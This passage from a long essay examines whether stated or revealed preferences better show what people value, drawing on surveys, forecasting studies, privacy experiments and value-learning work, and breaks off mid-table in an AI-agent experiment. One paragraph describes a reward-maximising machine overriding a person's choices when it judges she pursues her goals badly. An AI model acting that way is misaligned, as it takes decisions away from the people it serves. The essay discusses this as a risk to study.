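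A person may also know what she wants and prefer not to admit it. The nurse might worry that "I would stop" makes her sound lazy. To get around this, researchers can run a *list experiment*, in which they ask people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Half of the sample see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would stop working if I could afford to". If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

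Another method, *randomized response*, uses a coin that only the respondent sees. She says "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. Half of respondents therefore say yes whatever they think. If 65% say yes, the other 15 points come from the 50% who told the truth, so the true share is again 30%.

Both methods protect individuals by adding noise. If 1,000 people take part in the list experiment and their counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on the 30% is about 13 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for a direct question. The researcher would need roughly 20 times as many people to match the direct question's precision. Neither method is much use to someone advising one person, because both are designed to hide what any individual thinks.

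Indirect methods, such as list experiments, are worth using when people have strong reasons to lie. In 2011 voters in Mississippi rejected an anti-abortion amendment. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later asked people how they had voted and compared the results with the official count. A direct question substantially understated the vote against the amendment, and the indirect methods came much closer. But Blair, Coppock and Moor's 2020 review of three decades of list experiments found that the bias in direct questions was typically under 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. If a direct question about work is off by 5 points, a list experiment with the same 1,000 people would be more accurate only slightly more than half the time, and some of its errors would be much larger.

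### Choosing and experiencing

Even a settled and honest preference can be for something that turns out badly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two meanings of "utility". *Decision utility* is the weight a person gives an outcome when she chooses, and it is the only one of the two that choices reveal. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels, moment by moment, while she lives through it.

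Kahneman and three colleagues showed in 1993 that people can choose the option with more total pain even when they have just experienced both. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, though less. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, apparently because they remembered how it ended and gave little weight to how long it lasted. If people can misjudge something that happened a few minutes ago, they might be even worse at judging a life they have never tried.

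### Predicting feelings

*Affective forecasting* is predicting one's own future feelings. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked students to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a romantic breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. The researchers compared these forecasts with the happiness of students who had already had the experience.

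| Students making the forecast | Happiness now | Forecast | Students who had recently had the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a breakup | 5.27 | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Currently single | 5.17 | 5.79 | 5.91 |

The single students' predictions were about right. Students who imagined a breakup expected to lose more than a point of happiness, but those who had recently been through one were as happy as those imagining it. The study compared different people, and only 36 students had had such a recent breakup. Some of them had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while the forecasters may have been imagining rejection. This confusion is less likely when people predict how they would feel about losing a job or a promotion. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that untenured professors overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure. Students also expected their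 assignment to a good or bad dormitory to matter more than it did.

Gilbert and his co-authors gave several reasons for these errors. People think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on, a mistake psychologists call *focalism*. They also underestimate how good they are at making the best of things, for example by deciding that the relationship was never right for them. This second reason applies only to bad events, which fits the students' accurate forecasts about new relationships.

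In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues traced part of the error to the wording of the questions. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general", then later ask how happy they are without mentioning the event. Most people took the first question to mean how they would feel when thinking about the event. Before the 2008 presidential election, Levine's team asked some students how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and others how happy they would be *about* his winning. Students accurately predicted their feelings about the result, but overestimated when they predicted their general happiness and then reported it with no mention of the election. They overestimated only in that case, and a clearer question reduced the error.

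Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the critics had left out contrary studies and miscoded some of those they included. The dispute matters less for a decision about retirement than for psychology. Levine and her co-authors agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, and they attribute only part of the error to the questions. The nurse needs to know about her general happiness. If she says she would feel lost without her patients, she may be correctly describing how she would feel whenever she thought of them, while telling an adviser little about how she would feel on an ordinary day.

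People are better at predicting how they will feel in ordinary life. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 Australians predicted their feelings for the next day and the next week, then rated them up to nine times a day. On a 100-point scale, their next-day forecasts of positive feelings averaged only about 3 points higher than their ratings during the day. They could also tell which days would be better than usual, but they exaggerated the difference. A day predicted to be 10 points more pleasant than a person's average turned out about 2.6 points more pleasant.

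The researchers call the errors small, which is fair for daily forecasts but generous for weekly ones. People expected their negative feelings over the coming week to be 16 points stronger than those they reported from moment to moment. The gap fell to 8 points when the forecasts were compared with people's memories of the week.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot forecast some experiences at all. Nobody can know what having a child is like without having one, and it may change what a parent cares about. Suddenly becoming rich might be similar. To test this, Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, sorted the studies collected by Levine and her co-authors into those about ordinary events and those about life-changing ones. The average forecasting error was about 0.70 standard deviations for the first group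 and 0.71 for the second. Mathony and Messerli conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken.

That claim is too strong. Only four studies concerned life-changing events, against 44 on ordinary ones. The statistical test treats the 926 people in those four studies as the evidence, but the comparison is between kinds of event, and the studies covered at most a handful of life-changing ones. Even if people's errors are the same size for both kinds, they may still be large. The result gives some reason to doubt that people are uniquely bad at imagining a transformed life, but it doesn't show that what they imagine can be trusted.

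### Living with a disability

Disability is the best-studied case of a life that outsiders have to imagine. In 1978 Philip Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents, along with some lottery winners and a comparison group. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed people rated their present happiness at 2.96 and the comparison group at 3.82. This difference is substantial, so the study doesn't prove that people adapt completely, as popular accounts often claim. But the difference is probably smaller than most healthy people would guess, and the paralysed group still rated themselves above the middle of the scale.

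In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and his colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people, who reported their mood at random moments for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy group. Healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse than this, and patients overestimated how much happier they would be if they had never been ill.

Studies that follow the same people over many years have found less adaptation. In a 2007 paper, Richard Lucas used German and British panel surveys to track people for years before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered. In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people regained roughly a third to a half of the life satisfaction they had lost. The findings on adaptation differ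 partly because some researchers measured mood and others measured life satisfaction, and a patient can have a pleasant afternoon while still judging that her life as a whole has got worse.

People can also underestimate how bad a problem would be for them. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* argues that they do this with problems that sufferers don't get used to, and names chronic pain and mental illness as the most likely examples. So before an adviser discounts someone's fear of a problem, it needs to ask people who live with that problem whether they have adapted to it. Their answers may be hard to interpret if they have come to want less because of their circumstances.

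### Choosing something other than happiness

Even if the nurse could forecast her happiness perfectly, she might not choose the option that would make her happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones studied this possibility in their 2012 paper *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 and allows six. Respondents said which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose.

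Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time, but the disagreements followed a pattern. When the answers differed in the scenario about sleep, people more often chose the better-paid job despite expecting to be happier in the other. Concern for purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain such choices. Two years later, the same researchers found similar differences in 561 medical students' rankings of the hospitals where they wanted to train, which had real consequences for the students.

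People may knowingly give up some happiness for other things they value, or they may expect money or status to lead them to choose badly. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right, and a value learner would act very differently on each. An assistant that steered people to whatever would make them happiest would override them in about one decision in six if the first is right, but would often help them if the second is.

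*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 126 aspects of life. Each respondent rated her current position on each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes. For example, she might choose between 2 more points of family happiness and 5 more points of having her traditions honoured. If one point of family happiness is worth three points of honoured traditions to her, she should choose family happiness, because 2 points of it are worth 6 points of honoured traditions. From 574,282 such choices by 896 people, the researchers estimated the value of one more point on each aspect.

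Family, money and health ranked highest. Parents valued one more point of "your children's health" as much as 67 points of an average aspect. Life satisfaction, which many economists use to measure overall well-being, was worth only about twice the average. The ranking is more reliable than the sizes of these differences, because no question offered a trade steeper than 8 to 1. The figure of 67 therefore depends on linking many comparisons and on the model's assumptions about error.

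The ranking also seems suspiciously respectable, with children's health at the top and status near the bottom. To check, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents which aspects someone might play down for fear of looking bad. These ratings explained 15% of the variation in the estimates, and correcting for them barely changed the ranking. In the revised paper, they give a range between the uncorrected and corrected estimates. This is sensible because people may praise family life for the same reasons they value it, in which case the correction removes real preferences as well as the effect of wanting to look good.

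Aspects of work ranked lower than the researchers expected, but this doesn't show that people wouldn't miss their jobs, because the questions concerned changes of 1 to 8 points from where people already stood. The nurse may have enough purpose to want no more, and still suffer badly if she lost it all. The same distinction helps explain an apparent conflict between surveys. In *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships*, Lomas, Felton and colleagues (2026) found that people in 22 countries put good character near the top and money lower down. Somebody who thinks she is already fairly honest but worries about the rent could consistently give both sets of answers. The respondents in the American study were also paid online workers with lower incomes than the general population, which may have led them to value money more.

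### Lives no one has lived

Philosophers have long used people's answers to questions about impossible lives as evidence of what they value. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain and believe that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. If he was right, people seem to care about actually doing things as well as how life feels from the inside.

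Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could either stay or return to reality. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most should leave. Only 54% said they would leave when told nothing about their real life. Unsurprisingly, just 13% would leave if their real life was in a maximum-security prison. But even when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay in the simulation.

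De Brigard inferred that many people refuse Nozick's machine because they are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. But attachment to the status quo cannot fully explain the answers either. About half of the students would give up everything familiar for a reality they knew nothing about, which makes little sense if only experience matters to them. Those who stayed may have been thinking of the mothers and friends they would never see again, rather than of the status quo itself.

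Dan Weijers tried to remove this attachment in 2014 by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in such a machine and half outside it. Respondents split almost evenly on which life would be better for him. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to plug into a machine, so some of the resistance is to the tanks and electrodes. The widespread refusal that Nozick relied on is therefore weaker evidence for the value of reality than it once seemed, though these findings don't prove that reality is worthless.

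De Brigard's reversal would be easy to apply to work. Interviewers usually ask the nurse to imagine leaving the life she has. They could also ask her to imagine that she has lived comfortably without a job for ten years, and that a hospital now offers her full-time nursing at her present wage. If she would keep her job in the first case but decline the hospital's offer in the second, her "I would keep working" is mostly evidence that she dislikes change. If she would also accept the offer, her answer is better evidence of how she feels about nursing.

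Waiting to see how people like a new life once they have it raises a further problem. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, imagines surgery that makes people want whatever happens. Everyone who has had it is content and loses all motivation to change anything. If later approval were enough to show that a choice was right, everyone should have the surgery. So what people say about a life while living it is good evidence of how it feels, but it can't be the only test of whether they were right to choose it.

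### Surveys about a world without paid work

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked 12,000 Americans about a future none of them has seen, in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, reports the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. A plurality wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the machines. Fewer than 30% thought that being free to pursue their interests would be a good thing, even among young people and non-voters, the groups keenest on the idea. More people wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to pay everyone a basic income.

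Ramamurti concludes that Americans prefer guaranteed jobs because they value work, but the preference could have other explanations. Some people may think it unfair to pay those who do nothing, or doubt that a government would keep paying them. The format of the question also matters. In 2017 Pew Research Center asked Americans about a future in which machines compete widely with human workers, and had them judge each policy separately. A guaranteed income won 60% support and a programme of paid national service 58%. Most people seem willing to accept either, so when a question makes them choose one, a mild preference looks like a rejection of the other.

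The world that Blue Rose described also differs from a windfall in ways that should change the answer. A lottery winner who stays at home is unusual, her friends are at work all day, and she can go back to work if she gets bored. In the imagined world, almost nobody has a job to envy or return to. Losing paid work might hurt less there because it would carry no stigma, or more because nobody could get it back. Even respondents who know exactly what they would do with a fortune have little basis for predicting their lives in this world. Their answers are better evidence of what they approve of now, such as effort and fair shares, than of how they would live or feel.

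Later Blue Rose polling should be read with more care. Its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) presents 79% of the public as worried that the government has no plan for the displacement of whole industries in a "tinderbox economy". *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks the firm's work on AI. It was published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies and so has an interest here too. ITIF's best objection is to a political advertisement Blue Rose showed respondents, which said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says this number has no credible basis. Campaigns routinely test advertisements, but a change of mind after watching one measures persuasion and shouldn't be reported as what the public wants.

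ITIF also dismisses a question about superintelligent AI as a "science-fiction hypothetical". That objection would also rule out the windfall question, which is hypothetical for most people who answer it. A better response is to look for people whose lives already resemble part of the imagined one. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found in 2009 that women predicted their enjoyment of a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the same man than from his photograph and profile, although most of them expected the profile to be more useful. Retired nurses could tell a working nurse a good deal about what her days would be like if she stopped working, but less about living in a country where everyone else had stopped too.

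## When words and deeds conflict, which shows what a person values?

In a survey at an American company, published in 2002, James Choi and three other economists found that 68 of every 100 employees thought they were saving too little for retirement. Of the same 100, 24 planned to raise their pension contributions within two months, but only 3 did so over the next four months. Most of these employees may have cared less about saving than they said, or they may have cared and never got round to raising their contributions. An adviser going by the survey would help them save more, while one going by the payroll records would leave them alone.

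### The case for choices

Paul Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice came with a test. If a person picks one option when she could have had another, she should never pick the second when the first is also available. Suppose the nurse's hospital offers her four long shifts or five short ones, and she takes the four long ones. If the hospital later adds a third rota and she switches to the five short shifts, she fails the test. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a shopper's purchases contain no contradictions of this kind, including indirect ones through a chain of purchases, a single ranking can explain them all.

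Consistent choices can be described by a ranking, but the ranking need not have anything to do with what the chooser cares about. A nurse who always takes the best-paid shift would pass the consistency test, but so would one who always takes the shift her manager wants her to take, or one who always takes the shift that comes first alphabetically.

A better argument for trusting choices is that choosing usually means giving something up. The nurse gives up money when she turns down overtime, but nothing when she tells an interviewer that she values her evenings. This is one reason people say they would pay more for things than they actually do. Choices can also draw on knowledge that the chooser couldn't easily put into words. A nurse who keeps refusing promotion to manager may have seen three of her own managers suffer in the job.

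The time and effort a choice takes also make it harder to interpret. Raising a pension contribution usually takes a form and perhaps an hour, yet payroll records show that most of the employees who said they saved too little did not do it. If that choice reflected what they valued, they thought a better retirement was worth less than an hour's effort, which few economists who study saving believe.

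### Rules, loyalties and beliefs

Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that people can have good reasons to act against their own preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each will get a shorter sentence if he confesses, whatever the other does, but both will serve longer if both confess than if both keep quiet. Suppose they keep quiet because they think it wrong to betray a partner. An observer who relied on their behaviour would conclude that each cared more about the other's sentence than his own. Yet each may want the shortest possible sentence for himself, and both will serve less time than if they had acted on that preference.

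Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill, that is sympathy, and your own welfare is one reason to help stop it. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and act to stop it, that is commitment. A nurse who stays on through a staff shortage out of commitment may know she would be happier elsewhere, but her attendance record is the same as that of a colleague who loves the work.

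Economists can reply that the first nurse prefers to be someone who stays. But if "preference" covers every motive for a choice, an adviser can no longer infer what would be good for her from what she prefers.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that a choice reveals a preference only to somebody who knows what the chooser believed. Romeo drinks poison when he could have lived with Juliet because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. We know this because he says so. An economist who wants to infer preferences from behaviour must either assume that people know what their options are or find out what they believe, usually by asking them.

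### Pensions and the default option

Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2008) draw a related distinction between a person's revealed preferences and her actual interests, which they call her *normative preferences*. They expect the two to diverge when she "chooses" by doing nothing, the options are complicated, she has little experience of them, somebody is marketing them to her, or the costs and benefits come at different times. A decision about a pension can meet all five conditions.

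Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Under this system, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees hired the year before, who had to sign up. At another company, new employees had to tick yes or no within 30 days, and 69% were in the plan after three months. When the company dropped this requirement and let new staff sign up if they wished, the figure was 41%.

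In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to handle such cases without guessing at people's motives. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the default, the order of the list or the time of day. Suppose that the two groups at the first company were alike and that nobody would go against the default under both systems. Then 49% would join under either system and 14% would stay out under either, so their choices give a clear ranking. The other 37% would follow the default, so the method gives no ranking for them.

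The employer still has to set some default, and that default affects only the people about whom the method reaches no conclusion. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst ignore choices that people made by mistake, for example because they misread a form. But the analyst would need evidence about what people understood, which the choices themselves may not provide.

Robert Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux doubt that correcting a person's mistakes always reveals a consistent set of preferences. They argued in 2016 that much of behavioural economics treats people as if each had a rational agent inside, with consistent preferences that human psychology distorts. In one of their examples, a man takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. Even with unlimited information, attention and self-control, he may still want whichever he sees first, and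 he could not work out by reasoning which of these desires is the mistake.

This objection is more convincing for cake than for pensions, because the man at the counter may have no complaint about his lunch, whereas many employees say they save too little. Their complaint is a good reason to enrol them by default, but an employer who does so for that reason is relying on what employees say as well as on what they choose.

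### The privacy paradox

In surveys, people say they value their privacy highly, but in experiments they give personal data away for very little. Researchers have called this the *privacy paradox* since 2007. One of the best-known experiments took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a project launched in 2014 gave bitcoin to undergraduates. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2018) describes how researchers surveyed about 3,100 students on privacy and other topics and asked for their closest friends' email addresses, offering pizza in return to a random half of the students.

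Of the students who were simply asked for their friends' addresses, 5.3% protected their friends by giving only invalid ones. Of those offered pizza, about 2.5% did. Students who had expressed more concern about privacy gave way about as often as the rest. This is not strong evidence that their concern was shallow, because the pizza changed the behaviour of only about 3 students in 100, and nearly 95% were willing to hand over a friend's address for nothing. With so few students protecting anyone, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference between the more and less concerned.

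The students also had to pick a digital wallet from a list in random order. When the wallet that best hid their transactions from the public came first, 78% chose it, compared with 65% when it came lower down. For the wallet that hid most from the company running it, 29% chose it when it came first and 15% when it came lower down. A wallet's position on the list does not affect how private it is, so at least some of these choices did not reflect how much the students valued privacy.

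Half of the students also read an explanation of how the wallets differed. They were more likely than the other students to choose the wallet with the most protection from the public, but less likely to choose the one with the most protection from the company. Among students who saw the latter wallet at the top of the list, 19% of those who read the explanation chose it, compared with 38% of those who didn't. "Privacy" seems to have meant at least two things to the students, who accepted less of one to get more of the other.

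The published version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), concludes that giving people more information does not stop them acting against their stated preferences. The earlier presentation suggested that surveys may not be the best basis for privacy policy, but the order effects are at least as good a reason to distrust the choices. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with website cookie banners, also gives reason to distrust choices. Hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted users towards whatever was easier to reach.

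In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) denies that there is any paradox. He points out that the surveys ask how much people value privacy in general, while the experiments record what they do about one risk in one setting. A student can think privacy vital and also think that a university project is unlikely to misuse a friend's address. Ajzen and Fishbein found the same mismatch in early research on attitudes. Solove adds that sharing data with one organisation doesn't mean giving up every protection, since a customer who tells a shop her address may still object if the shop sells it. He also thinks it is rational for people to stop trying to manage their data, because nobody could keep track of thousands of organisations and what they might do with it.

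A German experiment is harder for Solove to explain. Shoppers bought DVDs from one of two otherwise identical online stores. One was a euro cheaper but asked for their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for their year of birth and favourite colour. Three-quarters of the shoppers said they had a very strong interest in data protection, yet nearly all of them used the cheaper store. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that shoppers showed no preference between the stores even when the prices were equal. Keeping their income private would then have cost them nothing. Perhaps they thought the risk was trivial, but if so, knowing that someone has a very strong interest in data protection does little to help us predict which data they will protect.

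Choices don't give a stable price for privacy either. In another experiment Cofone cites, people wanted more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods, the ratio is typically just under three.

Cofone thinks people disclose data because they don't know the risks, and tested this against the rival explanation that they give in to temptation. The 357 participants could choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could decide at once or wait a week to learn more about the website. A person who lacks information should be willing to pay to wait, while one who expects to be tempted should be willing to pay to commit early. When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% waited, and 10% locked in the private voucher when deciding early cost a dollar.

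A difference of that size, in groups of about 120, could easily be chance. Cofone puts more weight on the rise in the share who waited, from 22% to 61%, when deciding early cost a dollar. But all the vouchers arrived on the same day, so anyone who waited got an extra dollar for a little trouble, and many may have waited just for the money.

The conflict is easier to resolve for a particular purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether people will protect their own data should rely on what people do, which shows that they mostly won't. Surveys are better evidence of whether people would welcome a rule that protects everyone's data by default, because someone who skips privacy settings may still be glad of a law that makes them unnecessary.

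### One behaviour, many explanations

More data would help with some of these disputes, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function *R*, which scores what a person does in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into actions. The planner contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. Her behaviour π, which includes what she would do in situations that never arise, is then

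π = *p*(*R*).

An observer sees π and has to infer both *p* and *R*. Suppose the nurse could resign after her windfall but stays in her job. At least three pairs of *p* and *R* are consistent with that choice.

| What she wants (*R*) | How she decides (*p*) | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay: 1 for staying, 0 for resigning | Picks the option with the highest score | Stays | Protecting her job |
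| To leave: −1 for staying, 0 for resigning | Picks the option with the lowest score | Stays | Helping her resign |
| Nothing: 0 for either | Keeps doing what she did yesterday | Stays | Neither |

The second row works for any person and any set of choices. Write −*p* for the planner that treats every score as its opposite. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so somebody who wants the reverse of everything and always gets her decisions exactly wrong behaves just like somebody who wants the usual things and pursues them sensibly. Watching her in new situations cannot separate the two, because they would act alike in all of them. An earlier ambiguity, whether she works for love of nursing or for the wage, was less serious, since a windfall could help to resolve it.

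Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the reversed theory is about as simple as the sensible one. The empty theory, that she wants nothing, may be simpler still, because it lists her behaviour and leaves out goals. A realistic theory has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. They prove that the reversed and empty theories are simple, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one. The claim that realistic theories are more complicated is a plausible conjecture.

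Nobody believes the second row. People automatically assume that others mostly try to get what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs similar *normative assumptions*, which it cannot learn from observation alone. In practice the third row causes more trouble. It describes the employees who kept their company's default pension arrangement and a nurse who stays in her job out of habit.

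One candidate for the missing assumption is *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that it may avoid the problem. It makes the second row very unlikely, since nobody would use scarce effort to find the worst option. It also gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. Resource rationality is the kind of assumption that the proof shows is needed, so it doesn't refute the proof. It also doesn't always rule out the third row, since a busy person might sensibly keep the default whether or not she cared about her pension.

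Wrongly assuming that people have consistent inner preferences could do real harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine built to maximise a person's reward can increase that reward by taking decisions away from her whenever it calculates that she pursues it badly. If Sugden is right that some people have no such preferences, the machine could override a person's actual choices to serve a rational self that doesn't exist.

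### Asking the person

If an adviser asks the nurse whether she wants to stay, the same problem arises, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always gets her decisions exactly wrong, she will say the opposite of what she means.

Suppose her reply matches what she wants with probability *h*, whichever of the two options that is. When she says "I want to stay", the likelihood ratio in favour of her wanting to stay is

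*h* / (1 − *h*).

If *h* is 0.9, the ratio is 9, and her answer raises a 50% probability to 90%. If *h* is 0.5, the ratio is 1, and her answer leaves the probability unchanged. Researchers have no independent record of what people want, so they have to assume either a value for *h* or something else that lets them calculate it.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think a person's own account can settle the matter, because such accounts vary with the order of the questions and the framing of the issue. This is a reason to use a lower *h*, but not to ignore what people say. Even when *h* is 0.7, the ratio is 2.3, which makes what people say about as informative as a typical attitude is about behaviour. Almost everybody already relies on the simple assumption that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to mislead, though the exceptions are hard to recognise.

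In their poker example, Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he does have them. Calling is rational in either case, even though the two goals are opposites in this hand.

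If Bob asked Alice what she wanted, she would presumably say "to win" in either case, because admitting the truth would spoil the flattery. If her sister asked her the next day, her answer would be better evidence of what she wanted. So Alice's words need interpreting, just as her call does, but the facts required, such as who was listening and what she stood to lose, are often easier to find than those needed to interpret a bet.

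### When people want only what they can get

Even when words and deeds agree, they may mislead. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox sincerely says he doesn't want them and walks away. Philosophers call a preference of this kind *adaptive*. Elster distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox doesn't notice that his wants have changed.

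Sen thought deprivation did this to people on a large scale. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, which asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned not to regard their own health as something to complain about, not because they were healthier. Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no clean water, but felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.

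Studying what these women bought, or whether they went to a doctor, would not have corrected their answers, because the same circumstances had limited both their behaviour and their answers. If a nurse never asks for a day off and says she doesn't mind, an adviser may count these as two pieces of evidence when one cause explains both. Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment* that feminist and critical race scholars have made the same argument about preferences concerning work, care, risk and standing up for oneself.

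Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge how well people's lives are going partly by what they are able to do and be, such as living in good health or getting an education. Nussbaum lists capabilities that she thinks everybody should have, whether or not they ask for them. This protects people who have stopped asking, but it also gives outsiders a reason to disregard what poor people tell them. Other philosophers, including Uma Narayan and Serene Khader, warn that what looks like an adapted preference may be a shrewd bargain. A woman who defers to her in-laws may be doing so to keep her children housed, and may know what she would do with money of her own. An interviewer who asked only whether she was content would miss this, but might learn it by asking her in private what she would do with her own income.

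### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

A record of what somebody prefers usually leaves out why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. People build their preferences from richer ideas such as honesty, beauty or health. If the nurse prefers working to stopping because she likes looking after patients, the preference will probably not survive a transfer to the billing department, but it might if she likes having company. A system that had learned only that she prefers working could not predict whether the preference would survive.

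Sometimes there may be no preference to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine somebody who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She might be unable to say that either is better. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, an extra $100 should be enough to decide it. But whichever she chooses, a system that learns from choices will record a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose modelling decisions in three steps: a person judges each option by several standards, weighs these judgements against each other where she can, and then acts.

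Since choices alone may reveal too little about those standards, they suggest that language models, which have learned from human writing how people use words like "helpful", could supply some of the missing information. This gives statements a larger role, but people are not always right about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none mentioned position when explaining their choice.

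Researchers who train AI systems have mostly not taken up these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 audit, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Five of its co-authors annotated the papers and judged that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9% based values on principles. In 91% of the papers, they found no mention of whose values the system should follow.

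The 82% figure is more reliable than the 79% figure. Two people read each paper, and they agreed 86% of the time on whether it relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Because most papers fell into one category, the readers would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 on the first question and only 0.22 on the second.

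The 82% also depends on how the auditors chose their sample. They started from four well-known papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected others that cited them, so it isn't surprising that most of the papers relied on preferences. Their figures describe that line of research better than alignment work in general. Their form also offered only "revealed preferences" or "prescribed principles", with "not applicable" for unclear cases, so a paper that used raters' comparisons, which are closer to stated preferences, had no category of its own. Long Ouyang and his colleagues at OpenAI had been more precise in one of the four starting papers, published in 2022. They wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense.

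## What do machines learn from what people say and from what they do?

A person who hands a decision to an AI agent can describe what she wants or show the agent her past choices. Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to test which of these better helps an agent choose as she would have.

### Thirteen gambles and a set of instructions

The experiment took place online between February and April 2026, and the analysis covers 267 American adults. Each person first chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later make similar choices for them. They had at least a minute to write and could look back at their choices. The researchers excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions, since an AI might have written it.

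Finally, she chose one gamble from each of 13 new pairs herself. She did not know that the researchers would compare her choices with the agents', so she had no reason to follow her own instructions just to make an agent look accurate. Her bonus came from one gamble, drawn at random either from her own new choices or from those an agent had made for her, so careless instructions could cost her money.

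Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent saw the person's 13 earlier choices, and the other saw the person's instructions.

| What the predictions drew on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
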